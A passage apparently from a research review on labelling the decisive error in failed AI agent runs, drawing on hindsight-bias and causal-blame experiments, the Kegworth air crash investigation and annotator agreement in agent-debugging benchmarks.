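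Fischhoff similarly concedes that learning an outcome can justify a new estimate. Someone who knows of four nearly identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas won, should raise their 50% estimate of the chance of a Gurkha victory after hearing that the Gurkhas won another. But the news doesn't justify believing that people who hadn't heard it would have given the higher figure, which is the error his later experiments measured.

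The objection is weaker for agent runs than for most human decisions. The record normally contains the instructions, every tool result the agent received and often its written reasoning, so the agent had little information that the annotator lacks. An annotator who understands the commands can judge from the record whether a step was sensible, and knowing the run's outcome should add little. An annotator who doesn't know Git has more justification for relying on the outcome, but the failure of a 40-step run is still weak evidence against any particular step.

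### Whether language models shift in the same way

Language models often draft labels, so the effect of outcomes on their judgements matters too. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave models 90 short everyday situations and asked how likely a given outcome was, with and without revealing that it had happened. When the prompt revealed the outcome but asked the model to set it aside, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave slightly lower estimates than without the outcome, the opposite of the human pattern. Leaving out the request to set the outcome aside raised the estimates by 3.93 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and by 0.85 for Gemini's higher setting. Jhang does not identify the cause and cites other studies that did find hindsight-like shifts in models. To test for outcome bias, Toubia and colleagues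 had GPT-4.1-mini imitate each of their survey participants. It approved of the physician's decision whether or not the patient died, but its answers were also unusually favourable to medicine elsewhere in the survey. Neither experiment asked a model to find the mistake in a failed run, so a team that uses model drafts should compare drafts made with and without the result.

### What to expect in failure-point labels

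The experiments give good reason to expect that annotators who know a run failed will label it more harshly. They may also be more confident in their labels, though there is little evidence for this. Fischhoff found that students who knew the outcome gave more reasons when they guessed what others had thought, and an annotator with more reasons may feel surer of the label.

When knowing the outcome makes an annotator harsher, which step gets labelled depends on how good each step looked to begin with and on whether the guideline asks for the earliest mistake or the worst one. Harsher judgement alone does not push the label towards the last step. For example, an annotator who did not know the result might rate three consecutive steps 1.5, 0.5 and 1.0 on Baron and Hershey's scale. If anything below zero counts as a mistake, none of these steps is one. If knowing about the failure lowers every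 rating by 1.2, the ratings become 0.3, −0.7 and −0.2, and the middle step is both the earliest mistake and the worst. If the original ratings of the last two steps were swapped, the middle step would still be the earliest mistake, but the last would be the worst.

The drop may differ from step to step. Fischhoff's relevance ratings suggest that it may be largest where something in the record fits the known ending, which can happen anywhere in the run. None of these experiments asked people to choose one decision from a sequence, so a prediction that labels will fall late in the run needs other evidence, such as research on the order of events in a causal chain.

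## Whether people blame the first or the last event in a chain

Experiments since the 1980s have found that people who read about a series of events that ended badly sometimes blame the first event and sometimes the last. Which one they blame depends in large part on whether the earlier events caused the later ones. This is easy to see in a short story but often hard to see in an agent's run.

### Stories in which the last event gets the blame

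*Counterfactual thinking in everyday life situations* (Segura and McCloy, 2003) describes the best-known example, which Miller and Gunasegaram devised in 1990. Jones and Cooper each toss a coin, and each wins £1,000 if the coins match. Jones goes first and tosses a head. Cooper tosses a tail, so neither wins anything. A different toss by either man would have won them both the money, and neither could control his coin. Yet most people thought the easiest way for the result to have been different was for Cooper to have tossed a head, and 92% thought Jones was more likely to blame Cooper than Cooper was to blame Jones.

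The preference for the last event is weaker in everyday stories. Segura and McCloy gave 132 students a story about Maria, who does some tasks at home, drives off and has an accident. The students said which task she could have skipped to avoid the accident. The last task was the most common choice whether Maria had done three tasks (29%), six (18%) or nine (26%), but it clearly beat all the others only when there were nine. In a second experiment, one of the nine tasks was reading a magazine, the only thing Maria did purely for herself. Students chose it 40% of the time when it came last, 31% when it came first and 19% when it came in the middle, while no other task reached 15%. An event that stands out can attract attention even at the start of a sequence, so people labeling an agent's run might blame a lone error message wherever it appeared.

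The results also depend on which answers people are allowed to give. Reuter and colleagues had people read a story about two employees logging in to the same computer. In one version, 40.0% of readers named only the later employee and 42.5% named both. In another, 47.7% named only the later employee and 36.4% named both. A labelling form that accepts only one step would force the readers who named both to choose, and the experiment doesn't show which employee they would have picked.

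Johnson and Drobny (1985) studied a related effect in judgements of civil liability. Frenga, Schweitzera and McCrea (2024), in *Reversal of Fortune*, describe their finding as a proximity bias, in which defendants seemed more blameworthy when fewer steps separated their negligent act from the harm. The finding concerns the distance between one act and its result rather than a choice between an early act and a late one, but it suggests that a mistake 20 steps before the damage may look milder than the same mistake two steps before it.

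In five experiments with 5,507 people, published in 2021, Henne and colleagues found that people generally treated later events as more of a cause than earlier ones, much as fans credit the last basket of a basketball game. The preference reversed when either event alone would have been enough to produce the outcome. The booking agent described earlier booked a flight on the wrong date and then a hotel above the budget. Either error alone would have made the run fail, so annotators may well mark the flight.

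In *A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios*, Quillien, O'Neill and Henne argue that people judge whether an event was a cause by imagining it going differently, and that they usually favour recent events because they do this more readily for them. Quillien and colleagues fitted a statistical model to other researchers' data on a three-event story about a package on a conveyor belt. The model estimates how likely people are to leave each event unchanged when they imagine alternatives. This probability was 0.92 for the first event, 0.71 for the second and 0.17 for the third. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with people's average judgements, compared with 0.81 for a simpler model in which people just favour later events. This difference modestly supports the explanation. If the explanation is right, annotators may overlook an early step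 because they don't imagine the agent doing anything else there.

### Stories in which the first event gets the blame

Wells, Taylor and Turtle (1987) found the opposite preference, for the first event. In their task, which Albacete, Contreras and colleagues later adapted in *Symptomatic Remission and Counterfactual Reasoning in Schizophrenia* (2017), someone sets off across town to buy one of a few stereo systems that a shop is selling cheaply. A speeding ticket, a flat tyre, a traffic jam and a group of elderly people crossing the street delay them, and the last stereo sells a few minutes before they arrive. The researchers varied the order of the delays, so a preference for the first can't come from a belief that, say, flat tyres waste the most time. When Albacete and colleagues asked which delay people would change, both the 78 patients and the 84 healthy volunteers tended to pick the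 first.

*Relative importance of prior and immediate events* (Vinokur and Ajzen, 1982) calls the tendency to give earlier causes more weight a causal primacy effect. In one experiment, 170 students judged how much each member of a team had contributed to its success or failure, and they gave more weight to members who had started solving the problem than to those who had finished it. In the other, 206 students rated the causes of four life events and again gave the earlier ones more weight. The effect came from the causal order of the events, not their order in time, and it appeared only when the events were about equally relevant to the outcome. The steps of an agent's run differ greatly in relevance, so labelers are unlikely to blame a trivial slip at step 1 just because it came first.

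### How much each event changed the odds

Reuter and colleagues illustrate independent events with a family's fish that will die if overfed. The mother feeds it in the morning, the children in the afternoon and the father in the evening, but no feeding causes another. People tend to blame the last event in a series like this, but the first event in a dependent chain like the row of dominoes.

*Crediting Causality* (Spellman, 1997) accounts for both tendencies with one rule. People consider how much each event changed the probability of the outcome, given what had already happened, and assign causality in proportion. For a failed run, the blame for step t would be

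blame(t) = P(success) just before step t − P(success) just after step t.

In the coin game, the chance of a match is 50% both before and after Jones tosses heads. Cooper then tosses tails, which reduces the chance to zero, so Cooper gets all the blame. With the dominoes, the first push makes it almost certain that the last tile will fall, and the later tiles change little. Spellman found the predicted effect in four experiments with college students, and the experiments covered both independent and causally linked events.

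The rule can assign blame to an early or a late step in a long run. Suppose an agent has 20 steps to merge two customer lists and send the result to a client. At step 5 it matches customers by name instead of account number, which mixes up people who share a name, and its chance of success falls from 0.80 to 0.30. It could still notice the mistake and start again until step 18, when it overwrites the original lists and its chance falls to zero. The terminal then prints a warning that 312 customers are missing. The chance of success drops by 0.50 at step 5 and by 0.30 at step 18, so the rule assigns the blame to step 5.

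In a second run, the agent matches the customers correctly, but at step 5 it chooses a slow method that leaves less time for checking. This lowers its chance of success from 0.80 to 0.65. At step 20 it sends the list to the wrong client, which lowers the chance to 0, so under the rule the last step is to blame.

| Run | Chance before step 5 | Chance after step 5 | Chance after the late step | Blame for step 5 | Blame for the late step |
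|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 (step 18) | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Second run | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0 (step 20) | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| First run, as it looks to a reader who misses the mistake at step 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 (step 18) | 0 | 0.80 |

The last row matters most for labelling. A reader who doesn't notice the bad matching at step 5 still thinks the run is going well until the warning appears, so the same rule now puts all the blame on step 18. A reader can therefore label a late step without having any general preference for blaming late events.

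It is unclear whether reading the run backwards helps. Spellman found that people's judgements depend on both the order in which events happened and the order in which people learned about them. But Segura and McCloy describe experiments by Byrne and colleagues in which the story mentioned the second player first, and people still tended to imagine the second player acting differently.

If annotators knew the true probabilities, Spellman's rule would lead them to the reference step that Shen and colleagues used, which is the one with the largest measured drop in the success rate. Both share a weakness with habitual mistakes. Suppose the agent matches customers by name 90% of the time. Its chance of success just before step 5 is then

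0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.35,

because the likely mistake already counts against it. Making the mistake lowers the chance by only 0.05, and step 18 gets most of the blame. Yet correcting step 5 would still raise the chance of success from 0.30 to 0.80. Anyone looking for the step to repair should therefore compare the corrected action with the original one, as the placebo rerun does, and not rely on the drop alone.

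It can also be hard to say whether events are independent. Segura and McCloy cite Wells and colleagues as evidence about causal chains, while Albacete and colleagues call the four delays in their version independent. Either description can be defended, because a speeding ticket doesn't cause a flat tyre, but without the ticket the driver might have got through before the traffic built up. If the delays are independent, people's preference for the first one is an exception to the pattern that Reuter and colleagues describe.

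### When the odds do not settle it

*When contributions make a difference* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) discusses a case from Mandel (2003) in which Spellman's rule gives the wrong prediction. Someone poisons a victim, who then dies in a car crash. The poison had already made death almost certain, so the crash hardly changed the odds, but people still choose the crash as the cause of death.

In their own experiment, 41 people judged teams of three athletes who competed one after another. Each athlete could score up to 10 points, and the team needed 15 to qualify. Sometimes the first two did so badly that the team could not qualify whatever the third scored. When all three athletes in such a team had the same low score, the third received about two points less blame than the others on a ten-point scale, as the rule predicts. But a third athlete who scored badly in one of these teams still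 received more blame than one who scored well, although neither could have changed the result. People labeling an agent's run could likewise blame a clumsy late step, even if the task had already become impossible.

The lower blame for the third athlete also depended on what that athlete knew. In a second experiment, 78 people read that the athletes did not know each other's scores, and they blamed all three about equally when the scores were equal. The agent in the Git run similarly wrote its pages without knowing it was in the wrong folder. If annotators judge the agent as people judged the uninformed athletes, they will not blame its later steps less just because the damage had already happened.

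People also prefer voluntary actions to physical events as explanations for an outcome. McClure, Hilton and Sutton (2007), in *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains*, studied both kinds of cause in chains that ended in harm, such as a forest fire. Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010), in *Selecting explanations from causal chains*, examined whether statistical principles could explain this preference. Those principles apparently can't explain all of it, because Gerstenberg and Lagnado report that people prefer a voluntary act even when a physical event changes the probability of the outcome by the same amount.

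In the invoice run, this should make annotators reluctant to mark step 9, where a scheduled job deleted the files, and more inclined to mark one of the agent's own steps. It doesn't help them much in choosing among those steps, but foreseeability might. *Judgments of cause and blame* (Lagnado and Channon, 2008) found that people's ratings of both cause and blame depend on how intentional an act was and how foreseeable its result was. Giving up access to a server, at step 8, is obviously risky, whereas copying only the PDF files, at step 3, may seem routine. Annotators might therefore prefer to mark step 8, especially as knowing the outcome can make the danger look more obvious than it was.

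A broken rule can affect whom people blame even when it has nothing to do with the failure. In some versions of the computer story, the first employee logged in when company policy didn't allow it, and the second followed the policy. The policy existed to keep someone free to answer the telephone and was unrelated to the fault, yet the preference for the later employee almost disappeared. An annotator may similarly mark a step where the agent ignored an instruction about the format of its notes, even though the run would have failed anyway.

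### What to expect when annotators read agent runs

Most of these experiments used stories with two to five events and readers without specialist knowledge. The story about Maria's nine tasks was unusually long. The texts were also short enough for readers to remember every event, whereas an annotator may have to find the connections among dozens of commands. The experiments can suggest which features of a run will lead annotators to choose an earlier or later step, but their percentages are a poor guide to how often this will happen.

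Many of the stories also involve several people, while a single agent usually takes every step of its run, so blaming the agent doesn't determine which step to mark. Frenga and colleagues reason that extra steps between a negligent act and the harm can sometimes make a defendant seem more blameworthy, because each step was another opportunity to prevent the harm. Extra steps in a run could similarly make annotators judge the agent more harshly without changing which step they mark, or could lead them to mark a check that the agent skipped near the end. The experiments are a closer match when several agents share a task, because annotators must first choose between agents.

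The wording of the question can change the answer too. Walsh and Byrne (2004), in *Counterfactual Thinking*, gave 96 students a game in which two players each pick a card and win if exactly one of them picks a red card. Both pick black and lose. When the students completed a sentence about how the players could have won, 40% changed the first player's card and 24% the second's, the reverse of the usual preference. But 70% of the same students expected the second player to feel more guilt, and 10% expected the first player to. "Which step would you change?" and "Which step was at fault?" may therefore produce different labels from the same annotator. The first question is closer to the definition of a decisive error.

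The steps of a run usually depend heavily on one another, which should favour early labels, but only if the annotator notices the dependence. In the Git run, the error message at step 23 does not mention the change of folder at step 2. An annotator who misses the connection may think the agent forgot to create a repository, which would be a new and independent mistake, rather than see the failure as a result of step 2. If this explanation is right, late labels should be most common in runs where the record doesn't connect the visible failure to the original mistake, and less common where, for example, the error message names a file that the agent changed at the earlier step.

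## What accident investigators learned about stopping at the last human action

Accident investigators also work backwards from a known failure, and they argued about where to stop long before anyone labelled an AI agent's run. There is no set place to stop, because every cause has its own causes.

The crash of a British Midland Boeing 737 near Kegworth, England, on 8 January 1989, which killed 47 of the 126 people on board, shows how far back a chain of causes can go. *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990) gives the findings of the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. The aircraft came down short of the runway because the left engine had just failed and the right engine was off. The crew had shut down the healthy right engine because they thought it was the damaged one. Metal fatigue had broken a fan blade in the left engine, and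 the blade had fatigued because it vibrated in a way that the engine's certification tests had not revealed. An investigator could stop at the pilots turning off the wrong engine, or could go on to ask who designed those tests.

### The stop rule

In an influential 1990 paper, *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described where investigators stop looking for causes. They tend to stop at an event that is familiar enough to explain what followed and that they know how to remedy, unless they run out of information first. Rasmussen calls this kind of stop rule "pragmatic". The stopping point depends on what the investigator finds useful as well as on what happened.

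Human mistakes are a familiar explanation for accidents, and they have standard remedies, such as more training for pilots who misread instruments. According to Rasmussen, investigators typically assign the "root cause" to someone directly involved in the flow of events, such as a pilot, a process operator or a train driver.

A developer reading the Git run could follow the same rule. A missing repository is a familiar error with a one-line fix, so step 23 is an easy place to stop. A developer who had already dealt with dozens of failed folder changes would be more likely to trace the error back to step 2. If Rasmussen is right, labels will depend partly on which problems the annotators already know how to fix.

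The psychologist James Reason distinguished active failures from latent conditions. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the system, and its effects usually follow quickly. A latent condition is a weakness that designers, managers or regulators introduced earlier, and it may do no harm for years until something else also goes wrong. Shutting down the healthy engine at Kegworth was an active failure. The latent conditions included an engine-vibration gauge with a pointer that was easy to miss, and pilot training that had not included a simulator with the new instrument display.

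For an agent, latent conditions often lie outside the run. Before the invoice run began, someone had scheduled the old folder for deletion. Annotators can't use a step label to mark a cause that has no step number, so they need a separate field for problems with the instructions, tools or environment.

### Marking the Kegworth flight

The flight recorders allow a timeline detailed enough to mark as if it were a run. Times count from the start of the vibration.

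| Time | Event | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | The left engine's vibration gauge reaches its maximum | |
| 19 seconds | The first officer has named the right engine, and the commander tells him to throttle it back | Earliest decisive error |
| About 21 seconds | The shaking stops, but the left gauge stays at its maximum | First visible sign of the error |
| 2 min 7 s | The crew shut down the right engine | Lock-in |
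| 7 min 23 s | The commander begins to review what happened, but radio calls interrupt him | |
| 14 min 58 s | The commander increases power on the left engine, and its gauge returns to the maximum | |
| 18 min 44 s | The left engine loses power | |
| 19 min 38 s | The aircraft hits the ground | Harm |

If the first officer had named the left engine, the crew would probably have shut it down and landed using the right one. The choice at 19 seconds is therefore the earliest decisive error. But Trimble identifies the cause as the shutdown almost two minutes later. He argues that throttling back the right engine did not lead directly to the accident. Throttling back would even have been appropriate if the instruments had given no clear answer, because the commander could then have reduced power on each engine in turn to find the faulty one. Trimble also thinks the accident would probably not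 have happened if the crew had kept the right engine running. The shutdown therefore also counts as a decisive error, and the choice at 19 seconds gets the label only because the rule is to label the earliest one.

The shutdown is the best candidate for lock-in, because the crew did not try to use the right engine again until the left one had failed. The 21-second mark, when the end of the shaking persuaded the pilots that they had chosen correctly, is a weaker candidate. The commander then delayed the shutdown to see how the aircraft behaved, which suggests he had not fully committed himself.

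The first visible sign is harder to place, because the gauge showed which engine was damaged before the crew made any mistake, but became evidence of a mistake only when it stayed at its maximum after they throttled back the other engine. Either way, the sign came before lock-in, whereas in the Git run it came long after. The pilots first noticed that something was still wrong when the left engine lost power, and at that point, in Trimble's words, "the accident became inevitable". An annotator who stopped at the first event that alarmed the crew would be more than 18 minutes late.

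Trimble also names changes that nobody in the cockpit could have made. He thinks the crew would probably have avoided the error if the vibration gauge had included a warning light, and that a cabin attendant who had seen flames from the left engine could have prevented the accident by telling the pilots. Both changes qualify if the only test is whether a change would have saved the flight. The definition of a decisive error excludes the missing light only because a decisive error must be a mistake made during the run.

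### Why the action made sense at the time

David Woods, Richard Cook and Sidney Dekker, who study human performance in complex systems, argue that hindsight makes a complicated situation look like a simple choice. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) discusses how knowing the outcome affects how people attribute error. Someone who knows how events ended sees a single path to the accident, a point where somebody made the wrong choice, and a clue that pointed to the right one. The person making that choice had many clues and several urgent tasks, and could not know which clue would matter.

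At Kegworth, the crew shut down the engine whose vibration gauge read normal, while the other engine's gauge was at its maximum. The mistake seems obvious afterwards, but each gauge was one of 16 dial-style readings, and its pointer was a small light close to a more prominent number of the same colour. The commander also had only 23 hours' experience on this version of the aircraft.

Dekker's principle, usually called local rationality, is that people's actions made sense to them at the time, given their knowledge, goals and focus of attention. If an action looks senseless, the investigator has probably not yet understood the situation. In *The Field Guide* (2017), Dekker presents a method to "reverse engineer" the changing mindset of the people involved. For each moment, the investigator has to work out what those people could see and hear, were trying to do, and believed was happening.

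Trimble reconstructs much of this for the Kegworth crew. The commander thought the smoke was coming from the passenger cabin. On other aircraft he had flown, that would have pointed to the right engine, but on this one the left engine also supplied some of the cabin air. Trimble doubts that this reasoning had much influence in the few seconds available. Many pilots dismissed vibration gauges because older ones had performed badly. In simulator training, almost every engine problem ended with an engine shutdown.

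Then the crew throttled back the right engine and the shaking stopped, probably because they had just disconnected the autothrottle, the system that sets engine power automatically, which let the damaged engine settle. The smell of burning also cleared after they shut down the right engine. Trimble concludes that it "would have required an exceptional crew to question the association" between their actions and the apparent result.

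He still found fault with the crew. They had acted faster than their training and manual allowed, and a longer look at the instruments should have shown them that the right engine was normal. Local rationality explains why people did something, but not whether they should have done it. An annotator judging foreseeability needs to answer both questions. The first requires a list of what the tools had returned before the step in question, and the second requires a standard for what a competent agent would have done with that information.

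### What experiments on investigators measured

Rasmussen, Reason, Woods and Dekker argued mainly from theory and from particular accidents. Kegworth can illustrate a stop rule, but we can't learn from it how often investigators stop too soon, or whether they do so because they know the outcome. To find out, someone has to give investigators a case in which the right answer is known.

Such studies are difficult to make realistic, because an investigator also chooses which information to collect. *Using simulated investigations for accident investigation studies* (Woodcock, Drury and colleagues, 2005) developed a method that includes this choice and ran three studies with it. *Investigating Industrial Investigators* (MacLean, 2010) also used a simulated investigation, with 39 professionals who did anywhere from one investigation every four years to more than 35 a year. Each investigator first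 read a safety report that gave either a worker or a tyre an unsafe history. They then saw evidence about an invented workplace incident that implicated the worker and the tyre equally, and divided 100% of the cause among the worker, the tyre and other factors.

Over two rounds, the investigators assigned an average of 45% of the cause to the worker and 30% to the tyre. Between the rounds, they received two new pieces of evidence, one against the worker and one against the tyre. This balanced evidence did not reduce their preference for blaming the worker. In their final answers, they assigned 51% of the cause to the worker and 28% to the tyre. They rated both new pieces as slightly supportive of what they had already concluded, at 6.10 and 6.15 on a nine-point scale where 5 was neutral.

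Some of the investigators had first taken a short lesson on tunnel vision, the habit of seeking only evidence that fits one's first idea. In this group, the difference between worker and tyre was no longer statistically reliable, but the smallest subgroup contained only six people. In a related experiment, students who had taken the lesson and read about an unsafe tyre appeared to overcorrect, assigning too much of the cause to the worker. Warning annotators about hindsight could similarly make their labels less accurate if a different bias was affecting them.

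*Measuring base-rate bias error in workplace safety investigators* (MacLean and Dror, 2023) used the same incident and combined its results with those of two earlier studies. The preference for blaming the worker was 0.97 standard deviations among professionals and 0.32 among lay participants. The professionals were also confident in their conclusions and believed they had been objective. They may have learned from real cases that workers are more often at fault than tyres, in which case the preference is partly a reasonable starting assumption. But the evidence in this incident was balanced, and their experience did not keep them from leaning toward blaming the worker.

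The form investigators fill in can increase their bias. In *An illusion of objectivity in workplace investigation* (2019), professionals and students searched a database of evidence and recorded causes either in their own words or on a common checklist of substandard actions and conditions. People with the checklist identified the causes less accurately and blamed the worker more, and professionals with the checklist looked at fewer pieces of evidence. Neither form removed the effect of an unfavourable safety history. Lists of error types on labelling forms should get a similar test, because they also offer ready-made answers before labellers have finished examining the run.

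The source of a suggestion may also matter. In an exercise from OHS (2024), a trade magazine, 26 of 40 investigators preferred an option from an officer with an industry background, and 14 preferred one from an officer with a public-safety background. This is weak evidence, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time if the investigators had no real preference. *Investigating Workplace Investigators* (MacLean and Schael, 2026) tested a possible remedy. Participants separated the opinions in a witness statement from the potential facts, either before or after judging the statement and the likely causes. Those who separated them before judging misclassified fewer opinions.

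Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*. All eight assumed that accidents result from several factors combining along a chain, and the researchers argue that the causes an investigator finds will reflect the manual's assumptions. They didn't compare the conclusions of people who used different manuals, so the effect on investigators is an inference. The inference is plausible, and labelling guidelines probably influence labellers in the same way. In *What you find is not always what you fix*, Lundberg (2010) adds that investigators don't always recommend remedies for the causes they find, and cites political as well as cognitive biases.

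Peerally and colleagues made a related criticism of hospitals in 2017, arguing that the name "root cause analysis" leads staff to look for a single cause and that the remedies that follow are often weak. Their article is a critique, not an experiment, so it can't establish how often hospital investigators pick the wrong cause.

The experiments provide good evidence that investigators favour human causes over equipment causes, but only indirect support for the claim that hindsight makes investigators stop at the last human action. None of them withheld the outcome from one group or offered a choice between an early and a late action by the same person.

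### Objections to looking further back

Investigators can reasonably reply that they need to know the outcome to work out what mattered. The Kegworth flight data recorder stored 63 measurements, and investigators used what they knew about the crash to choose which ones to examine closely. They needed the damaged engine to discover that a blade had broken, and had to know which engine was damaged before they could ask why the shaking had stopped.

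This justifies using the outcome to find causes, but not to judge the crew. Trimble's finding that the pilots acted too quickly depends on their training and their manual, and would be just as true if the left engine had kept running until they landed. Annotators can separate the two tasks in the same way, although the laboratory experiments on hindsight suggest that this is hard to do by effort alone.

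An investigator can also take local rationality too far. Almost any action can look sensible with enough context, so an investigator who assumes that every action made sense will never find an unreasonable one. Asking what other competent people would have done with the same information helps to identify unreasonable actions.

Another objection is that tracing causes back has no natural end and can leave no one clearly responsible. Each step back adds people who contributed a little, and there is less evidence about what would have happened if they had acted differently. At Kegworth, the chain soon reaches the pilots' instructors, the designers of the instrument display and the officials who approved the engine. Peerally and colleagues call this the problem of many hands. In *The Field Guide*, Dekker rejects the idea of a root or primary cause, but a developer with time for one repair still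 has to choose which cause to fix.

Trimble stated a short cause, listed five factors that contributed to the crew's response, and made 31 safety recommendations on subjects from engine testing to seat design. This let him name the crew's action without presenting it as the only thing to fix. Stopping at a cause with a known remedy is also sensible if the remedy works. Telling pilots to take more time may help some of them, but a warning light would help even a pilot in a hurry. For the Git run, a rule that makes the terminal show the current folder after every command might prevent more failures than an instruction to be careful.

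### From accidents to agent runs

Unlike most accidents, an agent run has a clear starting point. An annotator searching backward for the step where the run went wrong can go no further than step 1, and anything earlier belongs to the setup. This stop rule is as pragmatic as any other, because it depends on what the log contains, but every annotator can apply it in the same way.

The preference for human causes may also lead annotators to blame an agent rather than its surroundings, such as a tool with misleading documentation. But nobody in these experiments judged an AI agent, so it is unclear whether people would treat one like the worker or like the tyre. When annotators choose among a single agent's steps, the stop rule is more likely to matter, because the errors in some steps are more familiar than those in others.

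An annotator also has a better record than Trimble had. The flight recorder stored vibration only once every 64 seconds, so investigators had to use later tests to establish how quickly the gauge had reached its maximum. The first officer could not remember what he had seen that led him to choose the right-hand engine. A complete log of an agent's run records everything the agent was shown. It is a less reliable record of how the agent interpreted that information, because the written reasoning may omit something that influenced the agent's choice.

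Trimble could say only that the Kegworth accident would probably not have happened if the right-hand engine had been left running, because nobody could repeat the flight to check. A team that suspects a step in an agent's run, however, can test that suspicion with reruns.

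## How people have labelled agent runs and where their labels fall

Most published failure-point labels rest on reading alone, but they still show where people place the blame when they know that a run failed.

The table compares six datasets. One of them, from *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), contains labelled failures of agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Three of the datasets have first authors named Zhang, from three unrelated groups, so the dataset names are the easiest way to tell them apart.

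| Dataset | Annotators | What they had besides the run | Step they marked | Agreement on the step | Where the labels fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Who&When, 184 runs | 3 experts on AI agents | The question the agents had to answer | Earliest decisive error, by the agent with the most serious mistake | Experts were unsure of 15–30% of their labels | Early in one system, spread out in the others |
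| Zhang and colleagues, LongRCA Bench, 1,140 runs | 22 computer-science students | Test result, a model's summary of the activity | Earliest decisive error left unrepaired | 40.3% of pairs chose the same step | Median of 48 steps before the end |
| Qi and colleagues, TrajErrBench, 486 runs | 3 per run, from a pool of 20 | Test result, details of the failure, three model drafts | Earliest mistake responsible for the failure | κ = 0.91 for customer service, 0.67 for coding | Middle to late |
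| Chen and colleagues, TraceElephant, 220 runs | 3 people who develop agent systems | Everything each agent received as input | Earliest step at which failure is inevitable | α = 0.64 | Early in two systems, spread out in a third |
| Zhang and colleagues, CUADebug, 204 runs | 2 | Failure signal, a model's proposed diagnosis | Earliest step that introduces a new causal error | 85.8% chose the same step | – |
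| Zhao and colleagues, *Failure as a Process*, 1,184 runs | 2 per run, from a group of 4 | A model's draft with evidence | Decisive error, lock-in and first visible sign | Weighted κ of at least 0.94 | Medians near steps 7, 12 and 16, in runs with a median of 27 steps |

All these annotators knew that the run had failed. For customer-service runs, the TrajErrBench annotators also saw which conditions the final database did not meet, and for coding runs they saw which tests had failed. Who&When does not state whether its experts had the correct answers to the questions, although they did revisit websites to check whether an agent had overlooked something.

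Nearly all the instructions also pointed annotators towards the start of the run. CUADebug's annotators confirmed the failure at the end, then worked backwards to the earliest new error, skipping any step that only carried over an earlier one. The instructions for CodeTracer, SearchAuditor and Traverse told annotators to look for the origin of the failure or the first mistake.

### How well the annotators agreed

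Several teams report kappa (κ), which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa (κ) of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. People who choose at random among dozens of steps seldom match, so for step labels κ is almost the same as the share of matching pairs. In TrajErrBench, 91.2% of pairs matched on the customer-service runs and 66.7% on the coding runs, with kappas of 0.91 and 0.67. Krippendorff's alpha (α), which Chen and colleagues used, also corrects for chance.

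The coding figure leaves out the runs on which annotators disagreed most. Qi and colleagues began with 110 coding runs and kept the 86 on which at least two of the three annotators chose the same step. On the other 24, no two annotators chose the same step, so the share of matching pairs across all 110 runs was about 52% (0.667 × 86 / 110).

In LongRCA Bench, two or three students independently labelled 294 of the runs. Of the 310 pairs of labels, 40.3% named the same step, 10.0% were one to five steps apart and 38.1% were more than 20 steps apart. Slight miscounts and close calls between neighbouring steps therefore explain little of the disagreement.

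Much of the students' disagreement concerned which agent was to blame. Two students who blamed the same agent chose the same step 59.0% of the time, while the labels of two who blamed different agents were a median of 42 steps apart. Even with the LongRCA rule about faulty instructions, students still had to decide whether an instruction already contained the error.

The high figure for *Failure as a Process* is not comparable with these because it is a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when annotators choose nearby steps and so can be high even when they often differ by a step or two. In the three datasets with the highest agreement, annotators also saw model drafts, which may have led them to the same answer. Differences in run length make the figures harder to compare too. The customer-service runs in TrajErrBench average 29 steps, while the runs in LongRCA Bench average 156.

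People also disagree about things that the definition of a decisive error assumes are settled. In Qi and colleagues' count of local errors, kappa was 0.54 for whether a step contained an error, even though annotators had to cite explicit evidence for each one. It was only 0.38 for whether the error was later repaired by the agent, persisted or turned out not to matter. (Kappa can be low despite decent raw agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they did here.) Several definitions exclude repaired errors, so an annotator who applies them has to make this less reliable judgement before choosing a step.

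A benchmark can rank methods consistently even when annotators disagree this much about individual labels. LongRCA Bench rescored six diagnostic methods 10,000 times on the runs with several labels, each time picking one student's label at random for each run. Its own method named the labelled step most often in every draw. But all the students followed the same rule and knew the outcome, so switching between their labels would not remove any bias they shared.

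### Early labels and late labels

In LongRCA Bench, labels fall a median of 48 steps before the end of the run. That median covers runs from five existing benchmarks, and the labels fall much earlier in some benchmarks than in others.

| Source | Task | Runs | Mean length in steps | Mean position of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Repairing software | 128 | 287 | 25% of the way through |
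| Terminal-Bench 2 | Working in a text terminal | 42 | 272 | 26% |
| VitaBench | Ordering and booking services | 108 | 55 | 45% |
| WebArena Verified | Using websites | 177 | 59 | 54% |
| TravelPlanner | Planning trips | 685 | 166 | 60% |

The labels vary widely around these averages. In TravelPlanner, which supplies most of the runs, about a third of the labels fall within 16 steps of the end, and another third fall at least 88 steps before it. A few labels are on the last step.

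In two runs of 162 steps each, one label fell early and the other near the middle. The early label, in a software task, was at step 27, where an agent told another to write a new parser but left out the instruction to connect it to the function that needed it. The middle label, in a travel task, was at step 84, where an agent proposed using estimated average prices because the search tools had found no suitable lodging. Labels tend to fall early when early planning governs the rest of the run. In 79 of 128 cases from the software runs, students blamed the agent that diagnoses the problem and instructs the others.

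Qi and colleagues found that labels in TrajErrBench often fall in the middle or later part of the run. They attribute this to agents first questioning the customer or exploring the code, and making their important decisions afterwards. In one of their customer-service runs, a traveller wanted to upgrade two flights on a budget of $200. Upgrading both would have cost $408, so the traveller asked about upgrading only the outbound flight. At step 25 of 49, the agent offered to do this for $152, although the airline's policy required the same cabin class on every flight in a reservation.

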